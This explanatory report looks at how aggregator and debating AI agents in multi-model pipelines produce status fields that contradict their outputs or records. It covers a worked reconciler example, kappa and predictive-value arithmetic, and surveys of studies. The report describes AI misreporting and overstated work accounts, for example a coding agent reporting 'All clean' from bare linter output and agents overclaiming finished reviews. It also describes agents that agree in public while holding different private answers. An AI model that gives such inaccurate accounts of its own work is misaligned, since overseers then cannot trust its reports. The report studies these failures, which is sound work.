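# Aggregator agents that misreport their own outputs in multi-model pipelines

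## What an aggregator reports about itself, and how a report can be wrong

An aggregator agent is an AI model at the end or hub of a multi-model pipeline. Several language models work on a question or task, and the aggregator reads their outputs and combines them into the system's final result. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the premise behind such designs, which is that a single model's failures may be easier to catch when several agents divide the work, exchange evidence and challenge one another before the final answer.

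An aggregator usually attaches a few short labels to its combined result, such as "consensus: true", "PASS", "all files reviewed" or a confidence score. These labels are status fields, and the answer, summary, verdict or action they describe is the substantive output. Developers add status fields because software can branch on a true or false value more easily than on four paragraphs of reasoning, and because a manager with three hundred results to get through will read the labels and open only the items marked as trouble. As a result, software and people often act on the label without reading the output it describes.

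A misreport is a status field that contradicts the substantive output or the record, which is the run's stored inputs, answers, tool calls and file changes. A contradiction counts whatever its cause, so the term does not imply intent.

### Four roles for an aggregator

A summarizer condenses several answers into one text, and its status field typically states where the models agree. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes a commercial example. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full research report on the same question, and a third model summarizes where the two agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. Microsoft calls the third model a judge, though it acts as a summarizer.

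*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the summarizer's job into two steps. After three models answer independently, an analyst model sorts their claims, agreements and conflicts into notes. A separate writer call then composes the final answer from only the question and the notes. If the analyst lists a point as agreed when one of the three models disputed it, the writer has no original answers to check it against. A human reviewer can still check the entry because the system saves the notes.

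A judge grades an output or picks between several. It typically reports a verdict (PASS, FAIL, or a score), often with a written rationale. For instance, the judge model that Wu and colleagues used to evaluate their system returned a whole number from 0 to 4 and a short rationale for every criterion on a list.

A reconciler receives answers that may conflict and has to settle on one. It usually labels the result "consensus: true" or "consensus: false", and if it had its own answer beforehand, it may add a "changed" field. Some pipelines determine agreement by counting votes instead of relying on a model's description. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system for improving search rankings in which three models independently judge whether to keep or revert a code change. The system takes a majority vote, and a human scientist breaks ties.

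A coordinator assigns work, tracks its progress and decides when to stop, using fields such as "task complete". *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, introduced a much-copied pattern for this. In every round the lead agent answers five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent goes next, and with what instruction. A reported loop or lack of progress adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, the lead agent rewrites the plan and the other agents start again with their memory of the conversation cleared. If the lead agent determines that the request is satisfied, the work stops. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable release of the pattern in July 2026. Microsoft's documentation describes a standard manager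 whose prompts come from the original paper, and warns that performance outside the original design is untested.

In some pipelines the label triggers a physical or simulated action. In the benchmark *RestoreBench* (2026), agents try to make a failed power-flow calculation for an electricity grid converge again. A coordinator returns COMMIT or REVISE, and COMMIT sends another agent's proposed action straight to an ordinary program that carries it out. The coordinator can commit an action that the other agent has itself reported as inapplicable. The program then logs an invalid action, the grid stays as it was, and the team has used one of its limited attempts.

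### A filled-in field proves little

Pipelines commonly pass status fields as JSON, a text format of named keys and values, and the developer fixes the allowed keys in advance in a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that the model will not omit a required key or invent a value outside the permitted list. A required "consensus" key will therefore always have a value, unless the model refuses or its response is cut off. If the schema permits only true and false, the model also cannot report that it could not determine whether there was consensus.

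A schema constrains the form of a status field but doesn't ensure that the status is true. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested models on 300 made-up restaurant orders, each of which a model had to turn into a structured object with a status of accepted, needs clarification or rejected for safety. One customer asks for a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu does not offer, so the right status is "needs clarification". One model returned a valid object that accepted the order, pineapple included. The strongest model's objects all fitted the schema, but only about four in five were entirely right. The study tested single models with a tiny menu, so its rates can't be used to estimate how often aggregators err, but the same limit of schemas applies to them.

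### Fields the record can settle, and fields it cannot

Some status fields restate facts that the record already contains, such as whether all the answers matched, whether the aggregator's answer changed between its first version and its last, or whether the agent opened the file. Anyone with the record can work out the right value without knowing the subject, and a few lines of code can do it without calling the model. The claim "all files reviewed" can be partly checked this way, since an agent cannot have reviewed a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' claims of a complete review with what the agents had read.

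Other fields, such as "well supported" or "confidence: 90", need judgement because no log entry corresponds to them. A single confidence score can hardly be false in the way that "changed: false" can, but one can collect many runs and check whether answers marked 90 are right about 90% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

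The border between the two kinds is not sharp, because a label like "the models agree" may be recomputable in one pipeline and a judgement in another, depending on the form of the answers. Code can check whether "reject" matches "reject", but deciding whether two research reports agree requires reading them.

A label can also be worded more strongly than the underlying fact supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that scans code for mistakes, and cut the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean," although the line shows only that the linter finished and changed nothing, not that it found no errors.

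*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a coordinator that marked a sales case as pending and gave as its reason that several functions, including the marketing agent, had issued no record for it. That may well be literally true, but the coordinating side sent only four messages in the whole run, none of them to the marketing agent. Checking whether a marketing record exists would not flag the statement, and only the message log casts doubt on the reason given.

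*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for status reporting, makes a related distinction between who claimed to act and who was observed acting. A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the server marks an agent as unreachable when its regular signals stop arriving. By design, the protocol carries no prompts or replies. It doesn't need them to track whether an agent is running or stuck, but without them its data cannot show whether two answers match.

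### A reconciler that gets both fields wrong

In a constructed example, models X and Y each review an application. X answers "reject" and Y answers "approve". A third model, the reconciler, first answers "approve", then reads the other two answers and outputs "reject", with the fields "consensus: true" and "changed: false".

Suppose the pipeline's documentation defines "consensus" as "X and Y gave the same answer" and "changed" as "the reconciler's final answer differs from its first". X and Y gave different answers, so "consensus" should be false. The reconciler went from "approve" to "reject", so "changed" should be true. Both reported values are wrong, and a reader can tell without judging whether the application should be approved.

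Suppose "reject" is the correct decision. Both fields are still wrong, because neither definition mentions correctness. A test that scored only the pipeline's final answers would mark this case correct, even though the report omits that one of the two reviewers objected and that the reconciler reversed itself. If the pipeline sends split cases to a person, that person won't see this case or the next one with the same labels, in which "reject" may be a mistake.

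A field like "consensus" can be tested only if its designer has written down what it means. If it means a majority and the reconciler counts as a voter, "consensus: true" is defensible, with two votes for "reject" and one for "approve". But "approve" had the same two-to-one majority before the reconciler switched, so the reconciler's own vote determines the consensus, and "changed: false" conceals that switch.

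No published study appears to measure this exact case, in which a reconciler declares consensus while adopting the answer it had opposed. The closest studies examine the labels debating models give their own agreement, the consensus a system declares for a group, summaries of debates, and judges' verdicts.

### Misreports, wrong answers, false consensus and lies

A few variations on the example, also constructed, separate errors that people easily run together.

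| X and Y answer | Final answer | Correct answer | Status field | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject, approve | reject | reject | consensus: true | misreport, right answer |
| reject, approve | reject | approve | consensus: false | wrong answer, accurate field |
| reject, approve | reject | approve | consensus: true | misreport and wrong answer |
| approve, approve | approve | reject | consensus: true | false consensus, accurate field |

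The bottom row, false consensus, is the most likely to confuse. It means real agreement among agents on a wrong answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, traces false consensus to two conditions. Models with a shared base or training tend to make the same errors, and models trained to be agreeable drift towards whatever answer the others seem to favour. Its remedies include more varied models and blind voting, but these don't address misreports. If anything, more independent models will disagree more often, which gives the aggregator more disagreements to misdescribe.

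A misreport fits better under what Reid and colleagues call inter-agent communication failures, which include a sender outputting incorrect information. Their main control for these failures is the structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In their example, a travel-booking agent stops and asks for details because the departure airport is blank. If the sender had entered the wrong airport, the form would have been complete and the booking could have gone ahead.

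A lie requires an intention to make someone believe something false, and a contradiction between a field and a record does not establish that intention. The contradiction can have other causes. A model writes a JSON object in order, so if "consensus" comes before "answer" in the schema, the model writes the label before the answer, and the format does not require it to revise the label afterward. The model may also take "no fixes applied" to mean "no errors". Some misreports might still be deceptive, but showing that would take evidence about why the model produced the label.

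### Why a field can be right 84.5% of the time and still mislead

Suppose an aggregator labels each of 200 items "consensus: true" or "consensus: false". The models agreed on 60 of the items. The aggregator labels 57 of those 60 "consensus: true", but it also gives that label to 28 of the 140 items on which the models did not agree.

| | Real consensus | No consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "consensus: true" | 57 | 28 | 85 |
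| Labelled "consensus: false" | 3 | 112 | 115 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The label is right in 57 + 112 = 169 of 200 cases, or 84.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an aggregator that wrote "consensus: false" every time, without reading anything, would be right in 140 cases, or 70%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two raters (here the aggregator's label and the truth) after subtracting what chance would produce, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The formula is

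κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.845, and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the labels fell at random at the same overall rates. The aggregator writes "true" for 85 of 200 items (0.425) and the truth is "true" for 60 of 200 (0.30). By chance both would be "true" in 0.425 × 0.30 = 0.1275 of cases and both "false" in 0.575 × 0.70 = 0.4025, which makes pₑ = 0.53. Kappa is then (0.845 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.67. The lazy aggregator that always writes "false" gets a kappa of exactly 0. A common rule of thumb calls anything between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement, so by that standard the field still looks good.

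But a person or program that acts on "consensus: true" needs the flag's positive predictive value, which is the share of "consensus: true" flags that are correct. Here it is 57 out of 85, or 67%, so about one in three is false. (Kappa is also about 0.67 here, but only by coincidence.) "Consensus: false" is correct in 112 cases out of 115, about 97%. Nearly all the errors are therefore in items labelled "consensus: true", which go through without a second look.

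Positive predictive value also depends on how often the models really agree. If the same aggregator, which flags 95% of real agreements and 20% of the rest, is given harder questions on which only 20 of 200 items have real consensus, it flags 19 of those and 36 of the other 180. Overall agreement barely moves, to 81.5%, but the share of flags that are correct falls to 19 in 55, or 35%. On easy material with 140 real agreements, the aggregator would produce 133 true flags and 12 false ones, for 92%. The positive predictive value of "consensus: true" therefore applies only to one aggregator on one mix of questions, and it falls as disagreement becomes more common.

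## Debating models that label their own agreement

Like a reconciler, a debating model often has to state how far it agrees with another model and give its own answer at the same time. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded both at every turn of several thousand exchanges, so one can compare a model's agreement label with the reply beside it, and then with how, if at all, the model changed its own answer.

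### Four fields in one generation

Qian gave committees of two or three models 50 opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice items from cross-national surveys. One asks whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Nobody can score such answers as right or wrong, so the study measures whether members changed their answers, not whether the debate helped.

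Same-model committees used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Same-family committees combined Terra with two sibling models, Luna and Sol, and mixed-family committees combined it with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Each member first answered alone, and then members replied to one another for four turns in two-member debates and five in three-member debates. Friendly turns included an instruction to look for common ground, and hostile turns included one to stress-test every position, including the member's own. Neutral turns had no tone instruction. The tone could change from one turn to the next.

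At every turn, the member produced four fields in one generation, in this order: a reply to the peer's message, an agreement label for that message, its current choice among the survey options, and a paragraph giving its position. The label had four levels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "leaning" for a view with substantial reservations. The other members received only the reply, so they could not react to a peer's label.

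The label records how far a model agrees with its peer's message, not with the survey question. In the debate about university education, Terra and Inkling both started from "completely disagree". Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right, but labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared the conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections, labelled its reply "leaning agree", and kept its survey answer.

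Here too, the label comes before the answer. This is less of a problem than it could be because the models reasoned before writing the object and were prompted to keep their choice and position consistent with the reply.

### The label against the reply

Qian had a separate model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each sampled reply with the message it answered and rate the agreement on the same four levels. Gemini did not see the member's label or the tone instruction. It rated 667 replies for each type of two-member committee and 731 for each type of three-member committee.

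The judge chose the same label as the member in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies, depending on the committee, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.85. It confirmed at least 97.5% of "strongly agree" labels in every committee, but agreed less often with labels in the middle of the scale. It rated 19.1% to 27.7% of the replies that members had labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement.

How much that matters depends on what a pipeline does with the label. Many would collapse the four levels into agree and disagree, which would remove any mix-up between "leaning" and "strongly". In same-model committees, the judge rated every "leaning agree" reply as one of the two levels of agreement, so the collapsed label would have matched its rating for all of these replies. In mixed-family committees, the judge confirmed about 60% of the "leaning agree" labels and rated another quarter as strong agreement.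 It did not rate the remaining 15% or so as agreement at all, and collapsing the scale would not remove those errors.

Qian checked the judge, Gemini, on a small sample of 50 replies, 20 labelled "leaning agree", 20 "leaning disagree" and 10 "strongly agree". A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the same inputs and matched Gemini on 44 of the 50 (kappa 0.83). Qian's own reading matched Gemini on 43, or 86% (kappa 0.80). With 50 cases, 43 matches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The sample leans heavily on the middle labels, where disputes are most likely, so 86% probably understates how well the judge does on an ordinary mix. Still, some of the gap between "leaning" and "strongly" may be due to two readers drawing the line in slightly different places, so it would be unfair to count all of it as misreporting by the members.

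### The label against the member's own answer

Code can check, without a judge, whether a member chose the same option as in its previous turn or, on its first turn, as in its initial answer. In two-member debates, members switched options in 4.1% of these comparisons in same-model committees, 5.2% in same-family committees and 4.8% in mixed-family committees.

The switches cluster in turns that follow pushback, a reply that the peer labelled "leaning disagree". For each label the member then gave its own reply, the table gives the number of such turns and the share in which the member switched options.

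| Committee | Member's label: "strongly agree" | "Leaning agree" | "Leaning disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 16 turns, 100% switched | 1 turn, no rate reported | 60 turns, 1.9% switched |
| Same family | 19 turns, 100% switched | 14 turns, 53.8% switched | 103 turns, 3.1% switched |
| Mixed family | 20 turns, 55% switched | 40 turns, 17.5% switched | 116 turns, 1.8% switched |

A member that kept disagreeing almost never changed its answer, so "leaning disagree" is a good sign that the answer stayed the same. In two types of committee, every "strongly agree" turn came with a changed answer, but in the third only 11 of 20 did (55%). Twenty turns are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Treated as independent, they are consistent with a rate from about 34% to 74%, and they are not fully independent because several can come from debates on the same question.

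Those nine turns are not misreports under the definition Qian gave the models. A member can accept an objection to its reasons and keep its conclusion, much as Inkling did over university education. The error arises when someone downstream changes the label's meaning, for instance by storing "agree" as "dispute resolved". A developer can easily do this by accident, particularly after first testing the pipeline with several copies of one model, where the two meanings coincided.

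Even the 55% figure applies only to turns where the peer had just pushed back. Qian's percentages imply that mixed-family members labelled about 330 of the sampled turns "strongly agree" and switched options in about 15 of them, or fewer than one in twenty. In most of the 330, the peer had just agreed with them. The label is also a poor guide to when members switched. Of roughly 30 switches in those committees, only 11 came with a "strongly agree" after pushback, and another seven with a "leaning agree".

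A changed option can overstate how much a model's view changed. In one of the 11 cases, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that this answer could sound evasive in a survey. Terra labelled its reply "strongly agree" and moved to "morally acceptable", but repeated that an orientation in itself needs no moral approval. The judge would count the new option letter as a new conclusion, although the argument was largely about how to read the question.

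### Tone moves the label and barely moves the answer

Under friendly instructions, members labelled 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies "strongly agree", depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. In two-member debates between copies of Terra, the share fell from 92.3% under friendly instructions to 16.7% under hostile ones. The shares for neutral turns were similar to those for friendly ones.

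The label that replaced strong agreement depended on the models. Copies of Terra mostly switched to "leaning agree" (71.3% of hostile replies in two-member debates), whereas mixed-family members chose "leaning disagree" in 43.7%. Only 9 of 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree", so an alert that fired only on that label would be close to useless.

Meanwhile, members ended a debate with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The instruction therefore affects the agreement field far more than it affects the position. A developer who changed a prompt from "seek common ground" to "stress-test everything" could sharply lower the agreement rate on a dashboard while the answers stayed nearly the same.

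Qian mixed tones within each debate, so this comparison has no final-answer rate for all-hostile or all-friendly debates. A supplementary experiment partly fills that gap. Qian privately instructed one member of a mixed-family pair to argue against the message it was answering, then compared the other member's responses in 300 cases with the instruction and 300 without. The instruction raised the share of responses labelled "leaning disagree" from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of responding members that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

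The labels still mostly described the replies fairly, since the blind judge's ratings confirm that the instruction shifted the replies too. The disagreement may also be substantive. Qian had the two open-weight models rate their own earlier position paragraph, once after the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating was "completely agree" with the filler in place but only "mostly agree" with the argument in place in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52. For Qwen at least, a "leaning disagree" exchange can weaken support for the reasoning without changing the conclusion, and a field that records only the chosen option would not show this.

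### Answers that change without a peer

If a pipeline drops the agreement label and computes "changed" from the stored answers, the field is accurate, but it still doesn't show that the other model caused the change. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on difficult multiple-choice questions. The study used 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under separate conditions, including reconsidering alone and seeing the other agents' answers.

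With no information from peers, the agents changed 36.98% of their answers. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent had kept its answer when alone and then switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. That happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs where the agent had kept its answer alone, or 29.3%. Of all the answers that changed after agents saw their peers' choices, 55.1% came from pairs that had also changed without peers, though not always to the same answer. If every change made after seeing peers' choices had been labeled "persuaded by peer", more than half of the labels would have been doubtful.

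The rates vary with the model and the wording of the request. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. On a second set of questions, an explicit request to reconsider produced about twice as many changes as a plain request to answer again (16.7% against 8.8%).

These figures are far above Qian's 4% to 5% of turns, probably because Hao and colleagues selected questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, where its answers were least stable. Qian also did not re-ask members without a peer's message to see whether they would have switched anyway, so even the 11 mixed-family switches may include some that the peer did not cause.

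### What a self-report draws on

A model's account of its own work may be wrong if the model doesn't look back over the material and check before answering. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this when giving a simple kind of self-report, whether an answer came from a supplied document or from the model's own knowledge.

A model read a one-sentence document, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", and then the question "What is the capital of France?" It answered "Tokyo". Before asking the model where the answer came from, the researchers edited its cache, which holds intermediate results from text the model has already processed and is used to generate the text that follows. They either deleted the document's entries or replaced them with entries for an irrelevant sentence, and left the entries for the question and answer unchanged.

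In every usable run, all four models kept reporting the document as the source. They could read the replacement, since they quoted it correctly when asked. The reverse edit had no effect either. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document stating that Paris is the capital, the model still reported its own knowledge as the source.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the document in place and replaced the cached state for the question and answer with the state from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then followed the copied state, so a model given an irrelevant sentence reported that the document had supplied its answer.

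The unchanged reports in the first experiment were arguably correct, since deleting a document afterwards doesn't alter where an answer came from. Together, the two experiments show that the report depended on state left over from answering, not on a fresh comparison with the document. When that state conflicts with the record, as in the transplant, the report matches the state. If a reconciler fills in "changed" or "consensus" similarly, having both original answers in its context would not guarantee that it compares them. Applying the result to reconcilers is an inference, since Afendulev and colleagues studied neither debates nor agreement labels.

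Their models were also small and open-weight, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the main experiments used one wording of the source question. They kept only runs in which the unedited model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, and in most conditions nearly all runs met this requirement. They make no claim about how reliable source reports are in ordinary use.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a debate experiment. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, they interrupted models that had just read their peers' messages and forced an answer before the models wrote any reasoning. In cases where Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer when left to finish, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered without seeing peers' messages. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% against 35.4%. So a debater often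 explains why it changed its answer after it has already settled on the new one. The explanation may still be sound, but it is weak evidence of why the model changed its answer. These models were also small.

### No direct measurement of a reconciler that switches sides

To measure how often a reconciler switches sides and misreports the switch, as in the constructed example, a study would need the reconciler's first answer, the answers it received, its final answer and its status fields, all from the same run. No published study appears to have all of these, but several have some.

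*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether aggregators switch their answers. In one test, an agent acting as area chair of a machine-learning conference reads a paper and four reviews and makes a recommendation, then a second agent, the program chair, issues the decision. The researchers arranged the reviews so that three vague ones opposed the paper's real outcome and one detailed review supported it. Across eight models, the final decision sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. Some of those decisions reflect the models' own opinion of the paper, so the researchers also had the models decide from the paper alone. Adding the reviews raised the rate by 17 percentage points on average, ranging from no increase for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3. This means aggregators can give up the answer they would have reached alone,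 although the figure compares rates across separate runs and does not track whether a single agent changed its answer. The benchmark scores the decision and has no consensus field, so it does not test whether agents report agreement accurately.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that produces almost the right records for checking whether models report agreement accurately. Two models start from different answers, and at each turn either keep their own or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when a comparison finds the two answers equal, and the transcript records which model switched. But the study measures whether a weaker judge then reaches the correct answer, not whether anyone describes the agreement accurately.

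Studies that compare what agents say in a group with what they answer in private also bear on unreported switches. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) exposed groups of agents to a persistent false claim. The agents came to give it as their private answer but rarely endorsed it in the discussion, so anyone reading the messages would have missed most of the changes. Earlier studies more often found the opposite, with agents agreeing in public and keeping their own view in private. Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah (2026) report this pattern across ten models in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. An agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed about 3% of the time at baseline, and roughly 40% of the time when its social situation gave it a reason to go along with the other participant.

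*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activations rather than their self-reports. Scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer. When an agent gave in, its activations still encoded the intermediate fact behind its original answer, along with the fact behind the peers' answer. The result doesn't show which answer the agent believed, but it does make an agent's stated agreement weaker evidence that its original view is gone.

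A researcher could probably make the missing measurement with Qian's published software. It includes an optional "chairman" model that turns a finished debate into one final answer, but the study does not analyse the chairman's output. The researcher could have the chairman answer each question before reading the debate, require it to fill in "consensus" and "changed" fields with written definitions, and compare both fields with the choices already recorded.

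## Systems that declare a group has agreed

Qian's agreement labels describe how one debater views one message. A multi-agent system often also needs a label for the whole group to determine when the discussion stops. Depending on the design, the agents vote, a judge model compares their answers, or a chair reads the discussion and declares a consensus. Missing a real agreement usually adds one more round. Declaring a false one does more damage because it ends the discussion in which the disagreement might have surfaced.

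### Stop votes in a number game

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents play a game whose only goal was to settle on the same number. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, saw one another's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The researchers instructed them to vote "stop" if all the agents appeared to be proposing the same number. The game ended once two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

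A stop vote is therefore a claim that anyone can check against the proposals, which appear in the same prompt. But the simulator only counts the votes and doesn't check them before ending the game. If four agents propose 20, 20, 20 and 35, and the three that proposed 20 vote to stop, the game ends as if the group had agreed, because three votes out of four are enough. In a group of 16, 11 votes are enough, even if the other five agents vote to continue.

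Berdoz and colleagues counted a run as valid consensus only if it stopped with every cooperative agent on the same number, and that number was one of their starting values. All other stops counted as invalid, whether the agents still disagreed or had agreed on a number none of them started with. If four agents start with 10, 20, 30 and 40 and all settle on 25, their stop votes are accurate, but the run counts as invalid because none of them started with 25.

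The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from Alibaba. Of 600 runs without malicious agents, 41.6% reached valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. For the larger model, the rate was 75.4% when the prompt described all agents as cooperative and 59.1% when the prompt included a warning that some might be malicious.

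Most of the failures were timeouts, in which the group never declared agreement. For the larger model, 32.6% of runs failed, so invalid stops can't have been more common than that and were probably much rarer. In another test, the researchers added one to four malicious agents to eight cooperative ones. Valid consensus became much less common, again mainly because groups ran out of time, and invalid stops stayed rare. But each of these setups had only 25 runs, and even zero invalid stops in 25 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

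### A judge that decides whether answers match

When answers are in words rather than numbers, something has to decide which ones count as the same, and Pitre and colleagues used a model for this. In their debates, typically among three, five or seven agents, each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasons and revised its own. A "consensus judge" received the question and the current answers and returned yes or no on whether the agents agreed. If yes, it also returned one canonical answer, the shortest clean version of what the agents had written. If five rounds passed without consensus, a moderator read the debate and picked the most likely answer.

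The prompt required the judge to accept aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasing, and to reject answers that name a different entity, give a different date or number, or only partly overlap. Applying both rules takes knowledge of the subject. The judge has to know, for example, that "Burma" and "Myanmar" are names for the same country, and that "John Adams" is not a short form of "John Quincy Adams", who was his son and also a US president.

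If the judge treats "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" as the same answer, the preference for short answers makes "John Adams" the canonical one. The system then records agents that answered "John Quincy Adams" as supporting a different president. Equivalence also depends on the question. "1914" and "July 1914" are equivalent answers to a question about the year, but not to one about the month.

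If a pipeline stores only the final answer, a reader can't tell whether the agents agreed on it or the moderator chose it because they disagreed. Pitre and colleagues avoided this problem by logging the moderator's actions and the number of rounds to consensus.

They did not measure how often the judge itself was wrong. The closest figures come from their labels for 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. In 55 of these (1.7%), the group treated meaningfully different answers as equivalent, though the label doesn't separate the judge's mistakes from the agents'. In 153 (4.8%), the agents appeared to agree but had an unresolved conflict. In 219 (6.8%), the moderator, supervisor or final step selected or output the wrong answer despite the signals available from the agents. An automated pipeline assigned the labels, and its detailed labels matched human ones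 fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 (1 would mean no missed or false labels).

The 1.7% may leave out the most important cases, because the labelled set excludes one-round debates, and a wrong "yes" from the judge in the first round ends the debate. About 18% of one-round debates ended in a wrong answer. In some of them the agents agreed on that answer, and in others the judge may have merged different answers, but the published counts don't separate the two. The labelled set also excludes any wrong "yes" that led to a correct answer.

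### What an accurate "yes" is worth

A consensus field can be wrong, as when a judge treats two different presidents as the same answer. Even when the answers do match, the field can mislead people about the evidence behind them. This second problem seems to be far more common. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus, in which agents converge without independently checking the answer, in 1,913 of the 3,211 failed debates (59.6%), about 35 times as many as had false equivalence.

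*From Debate to Decision* (2026) measured how often debate leads agents that disagree to settle unanimously on a wrong answer. By the third round, this had happened on 469 of the 1,963 questions where the agents initially disagreed (23.9%). A "consensus: true" field would have accurately reported the agreement in all 469 cases, even though the answers were wrong.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) used the record to compute agreement and accuracy as separate measures, so no agent had to declare that the group had agreed. Groups of agents estimated how many workers a business needed in each of three roles, and each agent held a private fact about the coming week. In a pooling task, the agents only had to combine the facts. In a reconciliation task, they also had to notice that two facts described the same contract in different units and that another contract had been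 cancelled. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its highest and lowest estimates for every role were at most one worker apart, and as accurate if its median for every role was within one worker of the answer based on all the facts.

| Task | What agents sent one another | Runs that ended in agreement | Of those, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | estimates and explanations | 223 of 240 | 220 (99%) |
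| Pooling | estimates only | 21 of 240 | 8 (38%) |
| Reconciliation | estimates and explanations | 100 of 240 | 92 (92%) |
| Reconciliation | estimates only | 38 of 240 | 1 (3%) |

The same definition of agreement, applied correctly every time, was an excellent sign of accuracy in the first row but almost useless in the last. Disagreement was also misleading in 72 of the reconciliation runs with explanations, where the median was accurate even though the agents had not converged. A system that waited for consensus would have withheld those accurate answers. The study has a single author. It reused the same eight problems per task across six models and five repeats, so its percentages may not apply to other problems.

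A field like this also needs to define who is in the group. Gao's agents could leave partway through, and the agreement measure counted only those present in the final round. A system that instead keeps counting the last position of an agent that has left or crashed may report a disagreement that the remaining agents have already settled.

Why agreement can be such weak evidence is partly a matter of probability. Lin and colleagues point out that votes add up as separate pieces of evidence only if the agents' errors are independent. In that case,

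log-odds after voting = log-odds before voting + Σ log [P(vote | answer is right) / P(vote | answer is wrong)]

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and both answers start out equally likely. Three independent votes for "yes" give odds of (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the second and third agents copied the first, the count is still three to zero, but it provides only as much evidence as one vote, and the probability is 70%.

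Agents may also agree only in their public answers. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected each agent's public answer in every round and, in a separate query, a private answer that no other agent would see. They counted dissent as withheld when an agent publicly gave the visible majority's answer but its previous private answer had been different. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model believes.

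Their mathematical model predicts when a group that starts out mostly wrong can recover. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, and a the rate at which agents that do so also adopt the majority answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which agents that see dissent move to the right answer. The correct minority grows if

(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a)

With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If agents withhold dissent more often than that, a small correct minority dies out and the group agrees on the wrong answer.

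In experiments with nine models, the more withholding exceeded the threshold, the less discussion improved group accuracy. Forcing agents to always withhold dissent nearly eliminated the improvement. Preventing withholding helped only one of the four models tested this way, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. The amount of dissent hidden behind a consensus field therefore depends heavily on the model.

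### Chairs in medical systems

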